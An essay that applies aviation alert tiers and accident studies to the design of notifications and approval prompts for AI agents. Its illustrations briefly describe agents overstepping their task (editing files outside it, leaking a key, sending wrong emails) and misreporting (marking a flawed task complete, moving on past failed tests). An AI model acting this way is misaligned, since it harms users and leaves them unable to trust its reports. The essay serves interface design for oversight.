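# Cockpit alerting tiers and the dark cockpit as models for AI agent interfaces

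## Cockpit alerts, AI agents and two kinds of user

An airliner's alerting system monitors the engines, hydraulics, electrics and other equipment, and alerts the pilots when something becomes abnormal. Engineers have spent decades working out which faults warrant an alert, how insistent it should be, and when the cockpit should stay quiet. Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, now face similar questions, and the cockpit is an obvious place to look for answers. How many of those answers carry over depends heavily on who receives the alert.

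A pilot is in cruise when the pressure drops in one of her aircraft's hydraulic systems. An amber light comes on, a tone sounds, and a line of text names the system. This is a caution, the middle of three alert tiers, so she must know about it now but can act a little later. She has practised this in a simulator. She and the other pilot find the checklist, work through it and fly on with the remaining systems.

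The second person asks an agent to chase late invoices and tidy the folder they came from, then goes to lunch and a meeting. Two hours later he finds that the agent has sent fourteen emails, two of them to a customer who had already paid, and has overwritten several files. No alert sounded, although the agent logged every step, ending with an entry that marked the task complete.

### What an alert is

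The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, defines an alert in its regulation *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) as an indication meant to attract the crew's attention and identify a condition that is not normal. The US Department of Transportation notes in *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) that some other official documents also apply the word to normal indications, such as a lit switch showing which mode is on. The FAA's narrower definition is more useful for agents, since most of what an agent puts on a screen reports ordinary progress.

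The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance that goes with the rule, describes the steps that lead from a sensor to a light on the panel. In the hydraulic case, a sensor measures pressure, and logic then determines whether the reading amounts to a condition the crew needs to know about. If one sensor fails in a system that has several, the pilots may not need to know, but the failure of a system's only sensor should produce an alert. The next step is to set the level of urgency, which determines the combination of lights, sounds, words and sometimes vibration used to present the alert.

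The last link is the human response. The FAA requires an alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and determine the corrective action, if there is one. It also notes that the action itself normally comes from a checklist and the crew's training, so a good part of what a caution means is not on the display.

Two kinds of unwanted alert come from different links in this chain. A false alert comes from a fault in the alerting system or its sensors. Cooper (1977), in *A Survey of the Status of and Philosophies Relating to Cockpit Warning*, written for NASA, describes a false stall warning during a take-off. It was so loud that the crew could not talk to each other, and they tried to stop with too little runway left. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, in circumstances where the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary. Better sensors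 would prevent false alerts but not nuisance alerts. Cooper's interviewees complained most often about the altitude alert, which sounded 1,000 feet or more before the aircraft reached the altitude the crew had set. Pilots got into the habit of "punching it out" without thinking.

### From separate lamps to central alerting systems

Older jet airliners usually had a separate device for each fault: a lamp, a bell, or a small coloured flag that dropped into view on an instrument. According to Cooper, the industry added these one at a time, whenever somebody identified a need. People compared some modern cockpits to the inside of a cathedral because of all the coloured lights. Cooper visited about twenty manufacturers, military establishments and government bodies, and nearly everyone agreed that airline crews were "overwarned". The exception was the makers of small private aircraft, but even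 they expected the problem to arise.

*Aircraft Alerting Systems Criteria Study* (Veitengruber, Boucek and Smith, 1977), written at Boeing under an FAA contract, tabulated the alerts on nine types of jet airliner. The older narrow-body aircraft had 9 to 15 different alert sounds, and the newer wide-bodies had 14 to 17. The number of warning-type alerts (red lights, red or orange flags, red bands on dials) nearly doubled between the two generations, and the number of lesser alerts rose substantially with each new design.

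Size explains only part of this. The 747 had substantially more than twice as many alerts as the 737, although it has only twice as many engines (four to the 737's two) and Boeing designed both aircraft in the same years. Boeing followed different ground rules for each, automating the 737 so that two people could fly it and keeping the 747's cockpit close to the older 707's so that senior crews could move across easily. New regulations and lighter but more complicated machinery also added alerts.

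The extra warnings came mainly from more complex autopilots and avionics, whose new failure modes added red flags that usually had no emergency checklist. Narrow-body aircraft averaged 4.5 warning-type alerts for every emergency procedure, while wide-bodies averaged 8.8. The wide-body figure is arguably more worrying, because it means red had become a weaker guide to whether the crew faced an emergency.

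No single airline flew all nine types, so the counts mix in the preferences of several airlines. The Lockheed L-1011 looks worse than it was because it had lighted pushbuttons where other aircraft had plain toggle switches. The study also counted the alerts an aircraft could produce, which is a poor guide to how many a crew met on an ordinary flight. These limits do less to explain the inconsistency between types. All nine used a bell for an engine fire, but not the same bell, and only five of the aural alerts had even a roughly standard sound.

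Most of the people Cooper spoke to wanted a central warning system as a remedy, though they were more divided over whether it should have a master warning light. Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas then drafted design guidelines together. In the early 1980s, airliners entered service with central alerting systems, called EICAS on Boeing's 757 and 767 and ECAM on the Airbus A310. In these systems, a computer receives signals from all over the aircraft, ranks them and shows them as text on a shared display, with a common light and sound to draw the crew's attention.

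The regulation took much longer to change. The FAA's rule of February 1977 prescribed discrete coloured lights, and the agency did not amend it until 2010. Until then, manufacturers who wanted anything more modern had to do extra work to show compliance, and the FAA had to write special conditions for them.

Centralising alerts brought order but did not by itself reduce the number of things that could trigger one. If anything, it made alerts easier to add. Veitengruber and colleagues found that panel space had run out, so designers were making single lamps serve several purposes. A text display has no such limit, and agent developers start without one too, since adding a notification takes only a few lines of code.

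### What an agent does and what its user sees

An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The user states a goal. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action based on that result. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished, gets stuck, or reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

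The user's view of all this usually comes in a few forms:

- The running log lists each step as it happens. It can be very long, and like a cockpit gauge it is useful only to somebody who is looking at it.
- An approval prompt asks for permission to take an action, and normally stops that action until the user answers.
- A notification reaches the user somewhere else, for example on a phone.
- The final report is the agent's own summary of its work.

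Not all of these are alerts. "Your task is finished" describes a normal condition, and an approval prompt may concern something routine. The final report also deserves some suspicion, because the model that writes it is the same one that made any mistakes. If the model missed that the customer had paid, the report will not mention the payment.

The invoice case fails at the first step in the chain, detection. The mail server accepted all fourteen messages, so as far as the software could detect, all fourteen succeeded. Software can easily detect a crashed program, a rejected password or an exhausted budget, but it has no built-in signal that a customer has already paid. Somebody would have to build a check for that, for example by comparing each address with the payment records. Until they do, no choice of colour or sound later in the chain will help.

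The effect of an approval prompt also depends on whether the user is watching, on call or away. A user who is watching has the log open and can interrupt. A user on call is doing something else but will answer a notification reasonably soon. A user who is away may be asleep or on a flight, and may not respond until the work is over. The same prompt is a small interruption for a user who is watching and a delay for one on call, but if the user is away, it can leave a two-hour job stopped in its third minute. Users also move between these states without telling the software.

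Cockpit design assumes the first state. For example, the FAA recommends that advisories, the lowest tier of alert, appear in an area the crew is expected to scan periodically. An agent's user who has closed the laptop has no such area to scan.

| | Airline pilot | Typical user of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains on the aircraft type and practises failures in a simulator | Has usually had none on how this agent fails |
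| Presence | In the cockpit, with a duty to scan the displays | Watching, on call or away, and may switch at any time |
| Number of tasks | One flight | Often other work, and sometimes several agents |
| Time to respond | Seconds for a ground-proximity warning, longer for most cautions | Seconds to many hours, possibly after the agent has finished |
| Failures known in advance | Many, through safety analysis before certification, often with a checklist | Some; others depend on the task, the tools and the user's own data |

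The right-hand column describes the common case, with many exceptions. A programmer who works with a coding agent all day learns how it tends to behave, and an on-call support engineer with a written procedure has much in common with a pilot. Pilots also sometimes meet failures that nobody foresaw. But a design that works only for well-prepared users will fail many people.

### Who has proposed aviation as a model

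The comparison between flying and working with AI is already familiar, partly because companies sell assistants under the name "copilot". In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz say they think AI systems should work with their users as a co-pilot works with a pilot. A co-pilot has their own skills, can take over tasks and can help monitor the situation, but the pilot gives the direction and is responsible for the flight. Sellen and Horvitz also draw four lessons from cockpit automation, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

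One problem is that people are bad at monitoring. In a classic experiment on watching for rare events, even highly motivated subjects struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. Another is that people who have been out of the loop have lost track of the situation when they need to take over. The essay cites a China Airlines 747 that fell 30,000 feet in 1985 after its pilot, who was relying on the autopilot, became disoriented following an engine failure. The remaining two are that unused skills decay and that people over-trust the machine, sometimes failing to act unless it prompts them.

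Applying these lessons to agents is awkward. The essay's main recommendation is to keep the human engaged in the work and to be careful about how much happens before a person has to step in, which removes much of the benefit for somebody who started an agent in order to do something else. Sellen and Horvitz do accept automation without detailed oversight where the stakes are low and the system's behaviour is well understood. The vigilance finding could equally support the conclusion that nobody should rely on a user reading a two-hour log, and that the alerts therefore have to be good. The essay says little about alerts. It calls for systems that alert users to problems intelligently, at the right time and with guidance on how to intervene, but it does not discuss tiers of urgency.

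Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, published in 2026, make a similar case for medicine. Most of them are eye specialists, and three work in flight safety at Lufthansa. They too prefer a "digital copilot" to an autopilot, and their main worry is the loss of skill. They cite a study in which endoscopists who had regularly used AI assistance became worse at finding adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, once the assistance was gone: the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points. Their remedies are mostly about training people. Clinicians would do a minimum amount of work without AI, and would practise in simulations where the AI fails, much as pilots do. (European rules, they note, require 48 hours in a simulator every three years.)

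That is a sensible programme for a hospital, which can tell its staff to attend. A company that offers an agent to the public can't send its users to a simulator, so the agent's interface has to either supply what a pilot learns there in the alert or work without users knowing it.

Ong and colleagues do not discuss alert tiers either. Both papers argue from cockpit automation in general, so neither is evidence for or against copying the warning, caution and advisory scheme. *Flight rules for clinical AI* comes closest, in a passage on language models that produce confident errors. It says that earlier safety-critical automation in aviation had "explicit failure modes and standardised alerts". An automatic landing system, for example, has a stated maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond that. The paper leaves open whether engineers can give generative AI comparable limits and get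 it to signal when it is near them. This question has practical importance for alerting, because a designer must decide what the conditions are before sorting them by urgency.

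## How aircraft sort alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, which took effect in January 2011, defines the three tiers. A warning is for a condition that requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a subsequent response. An advisory requires awareness, though not necessarily immediate, and may require a subsequent response.

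A designer sorting a new alert has to work out how soon the crew must know about the condition and how soon they must act on it. Warnings and cautions both require the crew to know immediately, but only warnings require them to act immediately. For example, a pilot needs to know about a drop in hydraulic pressure as promptly as an engine fire, but has time to find the checklist before dealing with the pressure drop. An advisory differs from a caution mainly because the crew doesn't need to know about it as soon. In both cases, any response can come later. No tier covers conditions that need an immediate response but not immediate awareness, because the crew can't respond to a problem they don't know about.

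### Why the tiers do not measure severity or probability

The tiers rank alerts by how soon the crew must respond, but even specialists sometimes write as if they ranked severity. In *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck*, a NASA study of five airliner types, Berman, Kochan and colleagues (2017) describe the messages on several of them as grouped by "level of severity". This usually does no harm, since conditions that can't wait tend to be dangerous.

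Some alerts are exceptions, though. *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019) lists autopilot disconnection as a warning. Nothing need be broken, and any airline pilot can fly by hand, but somebody has to take the controls at once. The paper lists low airspeed as a caution, although it can end in a stall and killed people in several of the accidents the paper covers. It is a caution because, if the alert comes early enough, the crew still have some time to add power.

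A fault's urgency can also change during a flight, often while its severity stays the same. A crew may have plenty of time to respond to a fault at 35,000 feet but very little just above a runway. The FAA notes that some alerts may need to move to a higher tier in certain phases of flight.

The definitions don't take probability into account, unlike the risk matrices common in business and software, which combine likelihood with impact. Engineers estimate how likely a failure is when they analyse the safety of a design, but once a sensor has detected a fire, knowing that fires are rare doesn't help the pilot.

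Airbus has a slightly different starting point. According to Berman and colleagues, its A320 has three failure levels based on operational consequences, labelled "safety", "abnormal" and "degradation". Although these sound like levels of severity, the recommended crew actions differ in timing: act immediately, be aware and then act, or be aware and then monitor. In practice, the two approaches probably sort most faults the same way.

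### What each tier looks and sounds like

An alert's tier determines how prominently the aircraft presents it to the crew. Most of the detail comes from the FAA's advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to meet the rule and lets manufacturers propose another.

| | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Usual attention-getter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-critical warning | Immediately | Immediately, almost by reflex | Red | Its own voice message or tone, with text or a graphic in front of each pilot |
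| Other warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Master warning light and a sound |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | Master caution light and a sound |
| Advisory | At the next scan | Later, if at all | Any except red or green | Usually none |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two of three senses (sight, hearing and touch). A pilot may miss a light while looking out of the window, or a tone while listening to a controller, but is less likely to miss both.

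Usually, a master light comes on in front of each pilot and a sound plays at the same time. The FAA recommends placing the light where a pilot can see it by moving only the eyes, and making it at least one degree wide from where the pilot sits, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The light and sound indicate only the alert's tier. To find out what is wrong, the pilot reads the text on the central display, which lists in a standard order the system (HYD), the part of it (1 or 2) and the nature of the problem (LOW).

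Because the text gives the details, the aircraft doesn't need a different sound for every fault. The FAA recommends one general tone for warnings and another for cautions. Based on several studies, it also recommends fewer than ten distinct tones altogether. The wide-bodies that Veitengruber and colleagues studied all exceeded that limit. Raising a tone's volume gradually over its first 20 to 30 milliseconds is enough to avoid startling the crew.

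Cautions typically use the same elements as warnings, since the crew must notice both immediately. Apart from colour, they differ mainly in how long the sound continues. A warning sound normally repeats until the crew acknowledge it or the condition ends, while a caution sound can play once and stop if the crew don't need a continuing reminder. Pressing the master light acknowledges the alert and resets the system so that it can announce the next fault.

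A master light is too slow for a few hazards. The pilot has to notice it and then look at the display to find out why it came on, and a pilot flying towards a hillside may not have time to do both. Time-critical warnings therefore have a dedicated voice message or tone, such as "pull up", and text or a graphic directly in front of each pilot, so that the pilot can respond without consulting anything else. They include warnings for windshear, terrain and an imminent collision with another aircraft, and they rank above all other warnings.

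The FAA advises that voice messages use words that prompt an instinctive response, spoken without panic because crews from different cultures might misinterpret a panicked tone. A message shouldn't begin with "don't", because a pilot who missed that word would hear the opposite instruction. Alerts can also use touch in place of one of the other senses. For example, the stick shaker vibrates the control column as the aircraft approaches a stall.

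These warnings often come without a checklist because the crew have learned the response in training. Short commands like "pull up" rely on that training, which an agent's users don't have, so copying only the style would leave out part of the design.

An advisory needs to engage only one sense, normally sight, and the FAA does not recommend a master sound for it. Any tone should play once. The text appears on the same display as the other alerts, or somewhere else that the crew regularly scan. The rule can omit a deadline for noticing an advisory because pilots who scan the displays regularly will find a new message fairly soon. An agent's user has no such habit, so a designer would have to check how long each condition could go unnoticed.

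### Why designers ration colours and alerts

Advisories may not be green, because green on a flight deck usually means normal. An advisory reports something abnormal, however minor, and a pilot glancing at green text could reasonably think nothing was wrong.

The rule limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. The FAA is concerned that crews who see these colours all the time will become desensitised to them, respond more slowly and make more mistakes. A manufacturer that wants to use red or amber for another purpose has to show an operational need. Weather radar and displays of nearby terrain meet this requirement. The FAA recommends a different colour for messages from air traffic control, even those with their own master light. Displays that can show only one colour, such as most head-up displays, have to distinguish the tiers by shape, size or position.

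Existing aircraft do not follow this scheme consistently. Of the five types that Berman and colleagues studied, the Bombardier CRJ700 shows advisories in green, while the Boeing 777 shows them in amber, indented to distinguish them from cautions. The rule permits amber advisories if something else distinguishes them, although one passage in the FAA's guidance excludes amber. The most consequential departure is on the Boeing 737 Next Generation, where most cautions have a light but no sound. Mumaw and colleagues explain that a recently built aircraft can fall short of a current rule because a new version of an old design can keep its predecessor's certification basis unless the changes are significant enough.

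The strictest way to ration alerts is to have none for conditions the crew don't need to know about. Otherwise the crew would have to read the message and decide that it didn't matter, possibly while dealing with a more important problem. Aircraft can still record the information in maintenance messages and "status" messages, which require no response from the crew and sometimes help in deciding whether the aircraft can make its next flight. On the 777, pilots see status messages when they call them up.

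### Three faults on an Airbus A320

When an A320's sensors detect an engine fire, for example, the red master warning light comes on and a chime repeats continuously. The problem appears in red text on the upper of two central screens, with the checklist underneath. The crew must respond at once, broadly by shutting down the engine and discharging an extinguisher into it. According to Berman and colleagues, each step disappears from the screen once the crew have completed it.

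The loss of one hydraulic system is a caution. The light and text are amber, and a single chime sounds for half a second. The pilots find out what has happened, make sure one of them is flying the aircraft, and then work through the steps, which appear in blue. As they do, the lower screen automatically shows a diagram of the hydraulic system, so they can see the effect of their actions. Afterwards they call up a page that lists the equipment they have lost and any changes to the approach, so the "subsequent response" can continue until landing.

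A minor fault might be the failure of a backup, which leaves the system working with less redundancy. The text is still amber, but there is no chime. The crew need to know about the fault and monitor the system, but may not need to do anything else.

The same hydraulic failure on a 737 Next Generation is also a caution, but the crew have to do more to identify it. An amber master light comes on, usually without a sound. A second light shows which group of systems is affected, and the pilot then looks on the overhead panel for the lamp for the specific fault. Both aircraft put the failure in the middle tier, so the tier alone is a poor guide to how good the alert is.

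The tier for a given condition can also change over time. Mumaw and colleagues describe how Boeing changed its alerting on the 767 and 747-400 for cases where sensors gave conflicting airspeed readings. At first there was no alert. Boeing added a text-only advisory in the mid-1990s and a caution with a master light and sound in 1997, although the physical condition was the same throughout. When Mumaw and colleagues wrote, the FAA had not set a required tier for several hazards of this kind, so manufacturers chose the tier themselves.

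### Alerts in 46 accidents and incidents

Certification shows that an alert exists and meets the rule, but it is a weaker test of whether crews will respond correctly. In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, a 2017 NASA paper, Mumaw writes that in his experience certification relies heavily on the opinions of pilots and other experts and gives a lot of credit for the mere presence of an alert. He therefore looked at what happened in accidents.

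He began with 132 fatal accidents and seven serious incidents involving large, Western-built airliners. He left out terrorism, pilot suicide and cases without a complete report. From these he selected 64, favouring the largest aircraft. By the time he wrote the paper, he had analysed 46 of them, which dated from 1998 to 2014. For each one, he used the official report to identify the hazards, the alerts that occurred, and how the crew's actions compared with what they should have done.

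Mumaw divides a successful response into five phases. The crew must detect the alert, understand it, select the right action, give that action the right priority and execute it properly. He found a failure somewhere in this sequence in 42 of the 46 events. Some events involved more than one hazard, so his count by hazard comes to 54 failures:

| Hazard | No working alert | Not detected | Not understood | Wrong action | Wrong priority | Poor execution | Total |
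|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to stall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Ground proximity | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Low airspeed | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Steep bank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Others | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 17 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 54 |

The low-airspeed cases fit the two-senses requirement well. Eight had no working alert, and in the other three the alert was only visual and the crew missed it. But two senses are no guarantee. In five ground-proximity cases, crews kept flying towards the terrain with the alert active, apparently because their attention had narrowed so much that they did not take it in. (When Mumaw and colleagues later examined similar cases, they noted that many of the accident reports raised the possibility of a sensory illusion that made pilots think the nose was rising.)

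When aircraft approached a stall, the stick shaker got the pilots' attention, but in nine of thirteen cases the pilot flying then responded quite differently from how he should have. In two cases the pilots had not been trained to respond to a stall warning. A more forceful alert would not have helped these crews much.

One failure of understanding involved the 737, which used the same horn for a loss of cabin pressure in the air and a wrong setting for take-off. A loss of cabin pressure should trigger a warning that reaches the crew through two senses, but the 737 used only sound. In 2011, following an accident in 2005, Boeing added a light to help crews tell the two problems apart, according to Mumaw.

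Mumaw's count of 42 failures out of 46 covers only flights that ended in an accident or a serious incident, so it is not a failure rate for cockpit alerting in general. He acknowledges that nobody outside the industry knows how often crews receive the same alerts and handle them properly, but the low rate of fatal accidents suggests that they usually do. He also defines failure broadly, including both hazards that had no alert and cases in which the alert worked but the pilot then flew badly.

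Designers should not conclude much from the many zeros in the wrong-priority column, although these might look like good news for a system designed to rank alerts.

The hazards on Mumaw's list mostly concern the aircraft's speed, attitude and path. Accident reports may rarely contain enough evidence to show that a crew ranked two actions wrongly.

The choice of hazards also limits the test. Most of the failures in the table involve flight-path alerts, so they are weak evidence against the tiers as applied to equipment. The central alerting systems of the early 1980s covered equipment such as hydraulics and electrics. Flight-path alerts stayed outside these systems and developed one at a time, with a mixture of voices, tones and lights.

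### The assumption that pilots are watching

Mumaw thinks flight-path alerts lagged behind largely because designers believed that pilots were already monitoring speed and bank angle effectively, so an alert for falling airspeed, for example, seemed unnecessary. The accidents suggest that designers overestimated how well pilots monitor them.

Mumaw and colleagues know of no document that records the designers' assumption, and infer it from how long the alerts took to arrive. They also point out that the technology for detecting these hazards reliably took time to develop. Still, technology alone does not easily explain the history of the low-airspeed alert. Boeing's early 737s and 747s had no such alert. The 747-400 of 1989 had a full caution, with a light, a sound and text. Yet the 737 Next Generation, which entered service nine years later, had only a visual change on the airspeed display,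 and Boeing did not offer a voice alert for it until 2010.

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a 737 Next Generation, crashed after its crew missed a low-airspeed alert that should have been a caution but was little more noticeable than an advisory. The crew's target speed on the approach was 144 knots. At 127 knots an amber box on the airspeed display began to flash, but the crew were behind with a checklist and did not notice. At 108 knots the stick shaker activated, and the pilot responded but handled the recovery badly.

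On Asiana flight 214, the pilot did notice the low-airspeed alert. The target was 137 knots and the alert came at 114, when the aircraft was about 120 feet above the runway and could no longer recover. An alert in the right tier is of little use if its threshold leaves pilots no time to act. Mumaw and colleagues suggest adding an alert for when the speed falls well below the target the pilots have set. This alert would have come earlier in both cases.

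Their study covers 28 events in which crews lost track of the aircraft's speed or attitude, all of which involved at least one alerting failure. In 20 of them, the earliest failure was that the crew got no alert or did not notice one. Designers of agent interfaces have less reason to rely on users to notice problems than aircraft designers have to rely on crews.

### Tiered and untiered alerts in two hospitals

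None of this compares an aircraft with tiers to one without. The best comparison comes from hospitals, where doctors prescribe through software that checks each new drug against the patient's other drugs and interrupts with an alert if two could interact harmfully. The doctor can accept the alert, for example by changing the order, or override it. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90% for these alerts.

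Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared a hospital that sorted its drug interaction alerts by severity with one that did not. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. Paterno and colleagues concluded that tiers improve compliance, and *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* also presents tiering by severity as promising.

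The difference is large, but the two hospitals may differ in many other ways, including their staff, their patients and how strictly they enforce prescribing rules. With only one hospital on each side, the effects of these differences can't be separated from the effect of the tiers. The software may also have forced the acceptance rate of exactly 100%. If it blocked an order while one of the most severe alerts was active, clinicians had to comply, and the rate reflects the block as much as the alert's label.

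The hospital's tiers also differed from a cockpit's in ranking alerts by severity rather than urgency. The prescriber was at the screen placing the order when the alert appeared, so the comparison has little bearing on a user who is away from the screen.

Unlike aviation, clinical software has no agreed set of tiers for drug-interaction alerts. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* calls tiering by severity one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but found no consensus on how many levels to use or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration has two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five.

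Labelling an alert as severe does not by itself keep people's attention, either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for almost half of the alerts, and the software often ignored patient details that would have shown there was no problem. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the prescribers were probably right to override the alerts.

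## Sorting an agent's events by urgency

Air traffic controllers also work with alerts, but unlike pilots, they watch many aircraft, fly none of them, and resolve most problems by talking to somebody. An FAA-funded project at the University of Chicago to rethink controllers' alerts had to develop tiers for this job from scratch.

For *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) searched six years of reports in a voluntary incident database and found 370 from controllers that mentioned an alarm, alert or warning. Most involved either the alert for aircraft about to come too close together or the alert for aircraft flying too low. They also interviewed three former controllers, who all complained of too many alerts. One recalled that these two alerts went off "100 times a day" with the same beep, so controllers had to look at the display to tell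 them apart.

They then proposed four priorities, based on how soon the controller has to intervene. The project's final report, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, gives them as follows:

- Priority 1 is immediate danger, such as an imminent collision or an occupied runway, and the controller must intervene urgently.
- Priority 2 is a risk of harm, such as a predicted conflict between two aircraft, and the controller will have to intervene soon.
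- Priority 3 is information that may require intervention, such as a fault in the radio beam that guides aircraft to a runway.
- Priority 4 covers diagnostic messages and equipment failures, such as a radar outage.

The first three priorities correspond roughly to warning, caution and advisory. The fourth is a separate bottom tier for equipment faults, which would make little sense in a cockpit, where the central alerting system mostly handles equipment faults. The sorting also took some judgement, since the faulty radio beam was a Priority 4 example in 2021 but had moved up to Priority 3 by 2025.

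The handbook also differs from the cockpit in ranking simultaneous alerts by both urgency and severity, while cockpit tiers depend on time alone.

Agent designers will probably find the method more useful than the four levels. At least three controllers score an alert on fifteen properties, such as how noticeable it is, who receives it and whether anyone can suppress it. They pick the properties that matter most, and a human factors specialist interviews them about their choices. Engineers build a prototype, the controllers score it, and the team repeats the process until the result is satisfactory. The team also writes down the reasons for each design choice, so that whoever changes the alert later knows what it was for.

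Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin tried this on a new alarm for microbursts, which are sudden, violent downdraughts. The choices of a small team from the controllers' union matched those of a large sample of controllers at a national meeting. This is decent evidence for the interviews but weaker evidence for the four priorities, which the researchers proposed themselves and based largely on incidents that controllers chose to report.

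A developer of agents could also start by asking users what they would do if they learned of an event and how much time they would have to do it. If they would do nothing, the event belongs in the log. Users' answers will vary more than controllers' do, since an accountant and a programmer may use the same agent for unrelated work.

### Applying the two cockpit questions

The two cockpit questions, how soon somebody must know and how soon they must respond, also work for an agent's events. But "immediately" is a poor answer when the user may be on a flight, so it helps to ask how late a response could still change the outcome.

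Agents also have an advantage over aircraft because they can often hold an action before it happens, whereas a pilot can't stop in mid-air to think about a fault. The table sorts nine events on this basis. The tiers are a first attempt, and some events would belong in a different tier for other kinds of work.

| Event | Time left to act | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has posted an access key on a public page | Minutes, and the harm may already have begun | Warning | Strangers can use the key until the user replaces it |
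| An unrecoverable deletion is about to run and nothing can hold it | Seconds | Warning | No response will help afterwards |
| The same deletion, held until the user answers | Until the delay starts to cost something | Caution | The files are safe, but the job has stopped |
| A payment above the user's limit, held | Until the payment is due | Caution, or advisory if it is due in some weeks | Only lateness can do harm |
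| The agent has edited files outside its task, and the software has paused it | Until somebody relies on the edited files | Caution | The user may need to undo the edits |
| A password is missing and the whole job has stopped | Until the user needs the result | Caution | Each hour without an answer is an hour lost |
| A test of the agent's code has failed, and the agent has moved on without fixing it | Until somebody uses the code | Advisory | The user must know, but can find out on returning |
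| The agent has spent 80% of its budget | Perhaps hours | Advisory | The user may want to raise the limit |
| The task is finished | None needed | Not an alert | Nothing is abnormal |

As the two deletions show, holding an action can lower it from a warning to a caution. Without the hold, the user has only a few seconds to respond, so the warning is nearly useless to anyone who isn't already looking at the screen. A designer who finds many warnings on the list should therefore first check whether the software could hold some of those actions. The access key stays a warning with or without a hold, because the harm now depends on what other people do.

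A failed test is also a weak reason to alert anyone while the agent is still working on it, because coding agents routinely run tests, see them fail and fix the code. The abnormal condition is that the agent has stopped trying, which the software must be able to detect.

The scheme fits less well when the harm is already complete. Suppose the agent deleted the user's only copy of a contract an hour ago. If nobody can recover it, no response is urgent, and a strict reading of the two questions would make the event an advisory, which most users would find absurd. Often the user can still do something, such as asking the other party for their copy before they clear out their own files. When nothing can be done, it seems sensible to borrow from the controllers' scheme and let severity raise the tier.

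### Alerts and approval prompts

Several rows in the table describe an action on hold, which users of current products would usually learn about through an approval prompt. An approval prompt looks like a cockpit alert, but responding to it has a different effect. If a pilot presses the master caution light when hydraulic pressure is low, the light goes out and the pressure stays low. Approving a prompt lets the agent act, so a user who does it without reading may let the agent delete files, whereas a pilot who acknowledges an alert without reading it loses some information.

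Doing nothing also has different results, since the aircraft flies on while a caution waits but the agent's job may not. (What should happen when nobody answers is a problem of its own, and depends on how the software reaches an absent user.)

A prompt therefore means that the agent needs permission, which is a poor guide to urgency. The user may need to approve a routine step within a minute because everything else depends on it, while a large payment can wait until tomorrow. Designers have to decide separately whether to hold the action and how soon to tell the user. Many held actions could wait in a list until the user returns. Some urgent events, such as the leaked key, need an alert even though the user has nothing to approve.

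Most products don't separate these decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent works. Most of those ask about each command or call to an outside service separately, so a request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts.

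Approval prompts often give the user little information. Some amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, as in the default settings of Manus, a general-purpose agent. Many coding tools print the raw command, which few people other than programmers can judge. A few systems, however, explain why an action is risky, some show the exact changes to a file, and Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan before it starts. Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans, while the single commands that account for most prompts get the least explanation.

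The prompts also vary little with risk. Some systems prompt the user about every action, and some only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer, and prompt the user when it tries to act outside it. All of these systems usually either show a prompt or don't. The closest thing to tiers in the survey is the administrator's policy in Cursor, a code editor, which can allow an action, warn about it, require an extra check or deny it.

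Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which has no real equivalent on the flight deck. It removes future prompts for the same action, even when the user would have refused. Wang and colleagues note that each click expands the agent's permissions and that few products help the user narrow them again.

The survey counts features described in public documentation, so it doesn't measure how often people see each kind of prompt or how well they answer.

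### Who assigns the tier

Aircraft engineers assign alert tiers to foreseeable failures before certification, and they have years to debate the hard cases. An agent's developer can't list every event in advance, because the same model may reconcile invoices and book flights, using tools the developer has never seen. Software therefore has to classify many events as they occur.

The wording of an action often isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. This is usually harmless, but the risk depends on how the user works and what they keep in those files.

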